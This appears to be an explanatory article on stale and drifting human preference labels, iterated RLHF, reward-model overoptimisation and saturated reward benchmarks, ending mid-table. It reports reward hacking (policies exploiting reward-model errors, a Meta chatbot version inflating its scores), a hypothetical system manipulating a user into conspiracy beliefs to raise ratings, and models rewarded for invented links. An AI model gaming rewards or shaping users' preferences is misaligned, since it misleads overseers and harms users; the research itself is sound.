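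The SFT result indirectly tests whether the corrections were stale. Training on them improved style, fluency and accuracy but lowered the pass rates on the other four dimensions by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The corrections were therefore probably worse than the new model's translations in several ways, though the three dimensions that improved are not a small subset of the seven.

The choice of training data probably explains part of the Hindi gain. The team used a classifier built on another language model, Kimi K2.5, to keep only corrections that made the style more modern or tidied the punctuation. Style and fluency then improved most. The team had no human style labels to check the classifier against. This kind of filtering also works only if a company already knows what its new model does badly.

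For Turkish, the team kept every correction and saw a smaller gain. That comparison can't show how much the filter helped, because the Turkish dataset was smaller and the model was already better at Turkish. A test on unfiltered Hindi corrections would have been more informative.

Claude and GPT-OSS come from different companies, which reduces the risk that the judge favours its own style. The translators confirmed the overall Hindi gain, but they found a 37.3-point rise in fluency, compared with 16.5 points in Claude's judgments, so their standards for fluency probably differ from Claude's. *StalePO* has no human check for Turkish.

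Comparing translations with the old human corrections would have been a worse way to judge the new model than using Claude. The team also calculated BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, using the human corrections as references. The new model scored 37.4 before training, 45.8 after SFT and 36.4 after StalePO. A company relying on BLEU would have chosen SFT and rejected StalePO, because BLEU gives higher scores to translations that copy the old wording.

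### The age of open preference data

Few companies publish their human labels. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for one family of models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). It did not release the data, on which it spent about $8 million, according to an estimate cited in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Researchers therefore keep reusing a few public datasets.

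| Dataset | Date | What people compared | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Released April 2022 | Answers mostly from Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | 74,000 helpfulness labels, plus an earlier base set |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2022 | Comments by Reddit users | 385,000 |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Released July 2023 | Answers from early chatbots | 33,000 |
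| HelpSteer2-Preference | Released October 2024 | Answers to questions that people had asked ChatGPT before April 2023 | 9,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Released March 2025 | Answers from 17 models popular in August 2024 | 40,000 |
| Arena 140K | Votes from April to July 2025 | Answers from 53 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | 140,000 |
| compar:IA | Votes since October 2024 | Answers to mostly French prompts | 250,000 by February 2026 |

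Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company collected HH-RLHF, a dataset researchers still use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, took 18,064 of its 41,787 examples from HH-RLHF. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 32 annotators gave new judgments on 1,400 HH-RLHF conversations. Those judgments can't show how people would rate a current model, because the answers are more than four years old.

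The Reddit comments are a special case because people wrote them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the preferred comment is the one that scored higher despite being posted later. Whether such a label is stale depends on whether the current model writes better answers than the Reddit user did.

Newer datasets have more careful labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from the chipmaker Nvidia, had three to five people label each pair of responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did the same in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and required people labelling science and coding questions to have relevant degrees or work experience. They report agreement between labellers of 0.89 (weighted kappa), but only after removing outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements. Careful labelling makes it more likely that the preferred response is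 the better of the two, but a later model can still write something better than both.

Nvidia still uses these labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, part of Arena 140K and some synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture for a later model. The reward model started from a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which may well write better answers than many of the ones it was trained to compare. The reward model still improved steadily on tests of judging ability during training. Nvidia used the labels to train a judge rather than as answers for the policy to copy, so response shift is the greater concern here.

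Recent votes are easier to find than they were in 2023. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that publishes its votes continuously. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses 174,000 votes from the HUMAINE project on 33 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. But LMArena (2025) stopped collecting votes for its 140K release on 25 July 2025, so the newest were 16 months old by December 2026.

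### What old labels still teach

Old pairs can improve a newer model even with ordinary DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. The 8B model's average benchmark score was 63.9 before this training. SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

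Their explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so neither has to be as good as the model's own. They showed this with a trivial preference for bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote about four. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without indicating a limit.

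The method also worked in a more realistic test. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model called Tülu 3 to prefer answers from a 3B Qwen model to those from a 1.5B one. Its average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 data, which used much stronger models. The quality of the preferred answers still mattered, since the gain shrank to 2.1 points when they came from a model 11.4 points weaker than Tülu 3.

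DPO may have worked here and not at Amazon because a larger model's answers are better than a smaller one's in many general ways, and a strong model can improve further in those ways. A model learns little from a correction to an older system's mistake if it no longer makes that mistake. The labels in these experiments came from GPT-4 or from the sizes of the models, so the results don't show how well old human judgments hold up.

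Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple classifier, that a student can learn from two teachers that are both weaker than it is. The useful part of the signal is:

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²)

Each α measures how closely a classifier matches the ideal one, with 1 as a perfect match. The better teacher has α_c, the worse one α_r and the student α_0. A student that is right about 70% of the time has an α_0 of 0.6, which makes the second factor 0.64. At about 90% accuracy, α_0 is 0.95 and the factor is 0.10. The same two teachers give the better student less than a sixth as much useful signal as the weaker one.

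Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, but old labels probably also lose value as the models improve. *StalePO* acknowledges that once a new model beats the old corrections on every dimension, the method can preserve the model's existing behavior but can't improve it.

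## When people's own preferences change

A stale label can still be right about the two answers it compares, unless preference drift means that the same people would now choose the other one.

A company's labels can show the same pattern for other reasons. Someone may choose differently an hour later without having changed their mind. The company may have asked different people, for example students in 2024 and lawyers in 2026. Annotators may also have worked out what they wanted only while grading, which researchers call criteria drift. To tell these causes apart, a company has to show the same people the same comparison more than once, both within a session and months apart.

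### Criteria that form during grading

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks.

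Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. People can also keep their labels consistent after changing their minds. One of these two participants said twice that they had given a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier marks.

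Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed grading criteria with more time, because participants kept adapting their criteria to what the model produced. If the researchers are right, each new model will prompt people to revise their criteria, even if their underlying tastes stay the same. Participants used the tool for 40 minutes at most, so the study can't show whether criteria settle after weeks of grading.

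### Repeating the same moral choice

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

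When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who weighed more features or took longer to decide were less consistent.

To test whether these reversals reflected real changes in preference, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then measured how often each person's models agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. If a person is only occasionally careless, the models from sessions one and five should agree about as well as those from sessions one and two, but if the person's priorities are changing, agreement should fall as the gap between sessions grows. Agreement did fall as the gap grew, but only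 weakly, with a correlation of −0.12.

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complicated approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many features throughout, with little change |
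| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

This doesn't cleanly separate changes in preference from noise. People who came to rely on one feature may have clarified what they cared about, or they may have been tired, and the researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't show which. Random answers would also make the models fitted to a person's different sessions disagree, since each was fitted to only about 60 choices. A more direct test would compare reversals within a session, which are mostly noise, with reversals between sessions, but the study's stability score combines the two.

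People with less stable preferences were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is inevitable because nobody can reliably predict random answers.

The growth in error over time is better evidence of drift. The researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. For networks trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies an increase from about 27% at the tenth question to 31% at the 240th, if its logarithms are natural. In the most stable group, error rose from about 15% to 17%. The study covered about eight days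 and tested laypeople's moral choices, so the figures may not carry over to ratings of chatbots.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions were fixed. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

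The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same voter, so a change in who voted doesn't explain the rise. The voter data are imperfect, though, because the site identified people by network address. Harder questions are a more plausible alternative explanation. The rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for language and difficulty tags, and it also appeared on easy English prompts. But the published log doesn't include the prompts, so questions may have become harder in ways the tags miss.

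Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). People seem to have raised their minimum standard for an acceptable answer without changing which answer they preferred.

A 2023 label that ranks A above B is therefore more likely to still match people's preferences than one that rates A as good. This makes changing preferences less of a concern for reward models trained on pairs than for judges that give pass marks, or for fixed human scores that a company keeps to check its judge. Shifts in taste could still have cancelled out in the steady average, for example if voters cared less about length and this helped the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others.

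### Giving older labels less weight

If preferences do drift, a developer can make recent labels count for more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each label's DPO loss by a weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Each label gets a weight of γ^(T − 1 − t), where T is the current time step, t is the step when the label was collected, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent step, T − 1, get a weight of 1. With monthly steps and a γ of 0.95, a label 6 months older gets 0.95^6 = 0.74, and one 12 months older gets 0.95^12 = 0.54. The weights also depend on the length of a step. With weekly steps and the same γ, the label that is 12 months older would get only 0.07.

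If nothing has changed, this throws away useful information. A standard approximation for how many equally weighted labels a weighted set is worth is:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a company has 1,000 new labels, 1,000 that are 6 months old and 1,000 that are 12 months old. Together they are worth about 2,830 new ones with monthly steps and about 1,650 with weekly steps.

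Son and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 over 100 time steps in one experiment, which makes 10,000 labels spread evenly over those steps about as informative as 3,850 equally weighted ones. NS-DPO still matched ordinary DPO when they introduced no drift, probably because 3,850 labels were enough for that task. A company with only a few hundred labels in a less common language might see worse results with the same γ.

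Allowing for drift also weakens the guarantees. The proven upper bound on NS-DPO's error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

All the drift in these experiments was artificial. In one, a reward model labelled the UltraFeedback pairs up to a certain time step, and a different reward model labelled the rest. When the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to about 20 points more accurately than methods that ignore time. When the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, NS-DPO and those methods did about equally well, though on a second dataset NS-DPO already helped at 70%. In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to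 German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60%, against about 55% for the standard methods.

These changes are much larger than the 6% to 20% in the kidney study, some of which is noise. The best γ depends on how much preferences have drifted, which a company won't usually know. For one dataset, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which they had chosen themselves.

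Discounting by age also treats every part of a preference as equally out of date. As Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) point out in *PEARL*, someone who starts to want longer answers still wants accurate ones. Their system learns which model's answer each user will like. When a prediction is unexpectedly wrong, the system lowers its confidence in the features involved and keeps its confidence in the rest. In tests with simulated drift, it beat methods that discount or discard all old data by 3 to 10 points.

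The Arena evidence gives little reason to discount older pairwise labels heavily for preference drift alone. Discounting them might still help because they usually compare weaker models' answers.

### Which preference to follow

A company that could measure drift perfectly would still have to decide which preference its judge should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. Ordering it would respect her current choice but defeat the purpose of her first instruction.

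Following a person's latest preference also gives an AI system a reason to change that preference. In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of exposure, will convert him.

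Keeping to the person's original preference doesn't solve the problem. If Bob was already a believer when the company collected his ratings, the system would keep him a believer even if he later began to have doubts. Retraining on new ratings might not help either, because by then he may want to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious rules allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, and sometimes doing nothing is the only option it allows.

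Averaging preferences over time works well when the differences are noise, because random errors tend to cancel, but it works badly when people's preferences have changed. If 80% of annotators preferred answer A in 2024 and 20% do now, the average is 50%, and a judge trained on it would rate the answers as equally good. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the right approach depends on why people changed, and that researchers should ask for their reasons as well as their choices.

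A third option is to follow people's considered judgments. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 71 chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived, about 44 hours later on average. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. The sample is tiny, and trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045).

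The interviews provide a stronger reason to wait. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Her later rating deserves more weight because she knew more by then. When a rating changes only because the person's taste has changed, it's harder to say why the later one should count for more.

### Whether AI changes what people prefer

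If using AI changes people's preferences, new labels may partly reflect the models people have been using. A judge updated with those labels would agree with people, but partly because the models had influenced them.

The best evidence that exposure changes people's preferences is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendly. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.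 Throughout the trial, people rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

A judge trained on first impressions would therefore overrate warmth. But the warm versions lost appeal with use, so the trial doesn't show that people come to prefer whatever they are given. People's attachment changed differently from their ratings. Over the month they became sadder about ending conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. A company would get a different answer about warmth depending on whether it asked people how engaging the model was or how much they would miss it.

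The Arena votes are consistent with better models raising people's standards, but they can't prove it because nobody controlled which models people used elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested for an immediate effect and found that seeing a stronger model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who had edited AI drafts to match their own style said they were more likely to use AI for such writing than before the study. This greater willingness to use AI doesn't mean they came to prefer AI-sounding text.

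There is little direct evidence on whether using a model makes people prefer answers like that model's. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to different models for several months and then ask everyone to compare the same pairs of answers. Kirk and colleagues came close to this design, but their participants rated only the version they had been using.

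## Collecting new human labels as the model trains

The oldest way to keep a judge current is to keep asking people. New labels on the current model's answers address both response shift and staleness, and they also reflect people's current tastes. Developers collect them in a loop:

1. Annotators compare answers from the current policy.
2. The developer adds the new labels to the old ones and trains a new reward model.
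3. The developer trains a new policy against that reward model.
4. Annotators compare the new policy's answers, and the loop repeats.

On-policy data consists of labels on answers from the current policy or closely related models. Lambert explains that each model has its own writing patterns, so these labels make the judge more reliable on the answers it will grade during training.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

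Anthropic ran this loop for about five weeks, updating its models roughly once a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the results and calls the method iterated online RLHF.

Before the loop began, annotators had made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between answers from an early model. They made another 52,000 using a system that usually wrote 16 candidates for each answer and showed only the one its reward model scored highest. The loop added 22,000 comparisons of answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

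Anthropic wanted these labels because its reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers, which reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce. When both answers in a pair scored above some threshold, the reward models' accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Anthropic suggests three reasons: the training data contained few excellent answers, the differences between good answers are subtle, and their scores are close together.

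To see the effect on training, Anthropic split its labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores were similar for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher. Two reward models built the same way may share mistakes, so the policy could start exploiting those mistakes before the scores diverge.

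A policy trained for high scores writes the kind of answer that the old data lacked. Labelling its answers supplies the missing examples but doesn't make good answers easier to tell apart. Even after training on all three sets of labels, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of test pairs from the early model, 70% from the 16-candidate system and 67% from the loop.

To compare new and old labels directly, Anthropic also trained two policies with the same settings, one using the 44,000 early comparisons and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. Both used about the same number of comparisons, so the benefit didn't come from having more labels.

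The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly loop, because a third of the mixture came from the 16-candidate system. The annotators also changed during the project, and Anthropic thinks their work probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better labelling. Singh and colleagues' RefreshAdvantage is a cleaner measure of what newer answers add, but it covers only questions with known answers.

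### How a fixed reward model fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training continues without new labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on most of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labelled, then optimised policies against these smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising but the true score peaked and then fell, a form of reward hacking called overoptimisation.

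Gao and colleagues track how far the policy has moved from its starting point with KL divergence, which they also call KL distance:

KL = average of ln(P_now(y) / P_start(y)) over answers y written by the current policy

As in the DPO formula, P_now is an answer's likelihood under the current policy, and P_start is its likelihood before training. KL starts at zero. If it reaches 20 for answers of 200 tokens, each token is typically about 10% more likely under the current policy than before training.

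With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fit the true score R, measured relative to the starting policy:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects one. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A higher α means faster improvement, and a higher β means the reward model's errors undo the improvement sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted scores up to n = 60,000.

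The peak for reinforcement learning is where the slope of R is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of βd. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, with a true score of 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79.

| d | KL | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 |
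| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse, but a developer who watches only the reward model's score won't notice.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more labels both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models barely beat guessing. Training a policy directly on labels doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

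### Dividing training into rounds

The same formula gives an estimate of how much the loop should help. Suppose a developer divides a run of length d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, and adding up their gains gives:

R = k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Splitting a run of length d into k rounds raises the final true score by βd ln k. In the example, one run to d = 9 ends with a true score of 1.09. Three rounds of length 3 add 1.68 each, for a total of 5.05.

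This is too optimistic to use as a forecast because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that a developer could raise the score without limit by adding rounds, so Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the loop over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They also used a large reward model in place of people, to label answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models trained on those labels had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards.

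After one round, the policy's true score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, even when the newest reward model was trained only on the latest labels. Because that reward model had no more labels than the first one and the policy restarted from the same point, the improvement must have come from labelling newer answers.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better still. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new labels but held the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels.

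Restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from that round, and they didn't recover after overoptimising in the second round. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

### Meta's experience

Meta used the loop to train *Llama 2*, with annotators supplying labels in weekly batches. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the answers it scores change, so Meta collected comparisons using the latest versions of the model before each new round of training. It trained five successive versions this way and collected 1.4 million comparisons in total. Meta saw no sign that its reward models were diverging from human preferences and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped, but it didn't train a version without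 them to test this.

Meta has since published more direct evidence in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the main training signal. The table shows how often four reward models matched the annotators' choices in each batch of labels from late 2024. Each reward model had trained on all batches up to the date in the first column.

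| Newest training labels | September batch (%) | October batch (%) | November batch (%) | December batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Reward models were correct about 56% to 62% of the time on batches newer than their training data, compared with 50% for guessing. When annotators chatted with the model live instead of reading saved conversations, the figure was 50% to 55%.

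These low scores show that the reward models predicted preferences in the next batch poorly, but retraining probably helped less than the table suggests. Adding the October labels raised accuracy on the October batch by 15 points. In a separate experiment that kept training and test pairs apart, training on new labels added about 4 to 6 points on pairs where three annotators agreed, and at most 2.4 points on pairs with a single label. The reward models in the table may have scored well on batches they had trained on partly because some of the test prompts or pairs had also appeared in training. The product and the annotators' questions were also changing, so the model's new answers weren't the only difference between batches.

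Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement from real users. The test changed the prompts, not the labels, but it supports keeping the training data close to the current model.

Overoptimisation still happened despite the new labels. The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, engagement among those who used it fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before.

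Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again with the next three versions. One failure is weak evidence for that threshold, but the gap between the two sets of prompts is a useful warning sign that needs no new labels.

### Cost and delay

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison and about a tenth of that for LLM judges. At the human rate, the labels from Anthropic's five-week loop would cost $44,000 to $110,000, and Meta's 1.4 million would cost $2.8 million to $7.1 million. The top of Meta's range is close to the $8 million estimate for *Llama 2* in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, which revised an earlier figure of $20 million after correcting for the number of turns in each conversation.

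More labels bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the developer allows. If K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 labels to 1 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 22%, because √(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5 = 1.22. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 labels, although the labels again came from a large reward model rather than people.

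The formula may not apply to the loop. Every answer in the experiments came from one fixed policy, and the proof assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about which answers are better. In the loop, the policy has already learned from earlier labels, so its answers reflect some knowledge of which are better. The result is a good reason to stop buying labels on an old model's answers, but it doesn't show how much more useful labels on new answers are.

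Even frequent labels lag behind the policy, because the reward model learns from the last policy's answers and then scores the next policy as it moves away from them. The Meta batches in the table were 25 to 41 days apart. Shorter rounds would reduce the mismatch, but each round needs more annotation and another training run.

### Who still collects fresh labels

*CharacterFlywheel* shows that Meta was still running the loop in 2025, at least for a social chatbot whose last version came out in April of that year. The goal was engagement, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that people use for work.

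Other developers train without collecting new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, uses an existing public reward model. It takes its prompts for this stage from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, discards the old answers, and has the reward model score the new policy's answers. This keeps the answers current, but the reward model is not updated. Nvidia's recent reward model also relied on public human labels.

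Public information about the most capable models is limited. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown.

### Less varied answers

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so two answers from the same policy may be too similar for the annotator's choice to mean much. Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* matched annotators' choices 80.7% of the time on pairs they marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time on pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

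Anthropic tried to keep the answers varied by giving annotators models from several rounds and stages of training at once. Meta took the two answers in each pair from different versions of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the writing is.

Training only on the newest answers can also make a model forget skills. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. The policy and the reward model may therefore both need some older data.

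### Labels are only as good as the annotators

In the experiments by Gao and Wolf and their colleagues, the labels were always correct because the large reward model defined what counted as correct. Aouad and colleagues also tried labels with random errors, but not with the consistent mistakes that people can make. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels add another source of error, since people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

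Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers. The annotators still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic hadn't expected them to check facts thoroughly. If the same people label every round in the same way, each new reward model will learn to favour answers with such links and will reward each new policy for inventing more of them.

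Annotators could catch this mistake by clicking on the links. More capable models may mislead them in ways that are much harder to check, and collecting labels every week won't help if the annotators miss the same errors each time.

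## Preference benchmarks and live voting

Collecting new labels every few weeks is expensive. A cheaper way to check a judge is to use a public benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs with a verdict for each. Judges eventually become too good for a benchmark to be a useful test. Live voting replaces the fixed set with new answers and new voters every day.

### When a test stops separating judges

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If one judge scores 96% on 1,000 pairs and another scores 97%, their scores differ by only ten pairs, and a few wrong labels in the benchmark could reverse their order.

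Saturation is a problem with the test. The judges may be right about nearly every pair in it but still do badly on other tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance, tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were factually and grammatically sound and similar in length, and human experts had rated one as better.

Reward models can reach about 95% on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, but four conventional ones averaged 52.7% on the writing pairs, barely better than guessing. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, so the true average may differ. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same kind scored 56.8% and 62.5%.

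### How RewardBench became saturated

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. Its four main sections contain 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

| Section | Pairs | What the better answer does | Leading model's accuracy in 2024 (%) |
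|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Responds well to an ordinary request | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows an instruction that the other answer only seems to follow | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Solves a maths or coding problem correctly | 97.3 |

The overall score also gave half weight to older sets of human preference labels. The leading model scored 74.3% on these and 89.0% overall.

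Many of RewardBench's answer pairs were easy from the start. In one group, the better answers came from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. By 2025 the top models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues at Nvidia wrote that the benchmark was no longer relevant for evaluating the best reward models.

They also found flaws in the pairs. In the maths problems, correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it after the heading "Answer". A reward model could pick the right solution from the formatting alone, and maths makes up about a ninth of the overall score. For some Chat Hard prompts, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better. This favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's labels, although GPT-4 scored only 86% on RewardBench.

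High scores had also stopped predicting good results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

Wang and colleagues used two harder tests instead, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs an answer from GPT-4o with a copy containing a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word. In its hardest comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. JudgeBench covers general knowledge, logic, maths and code. The table compares two of Nvidia's new reward models with an older one, and shows how the policies trained against them scored on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions graded by an LLM judge.

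| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, trained on multilingual labels | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
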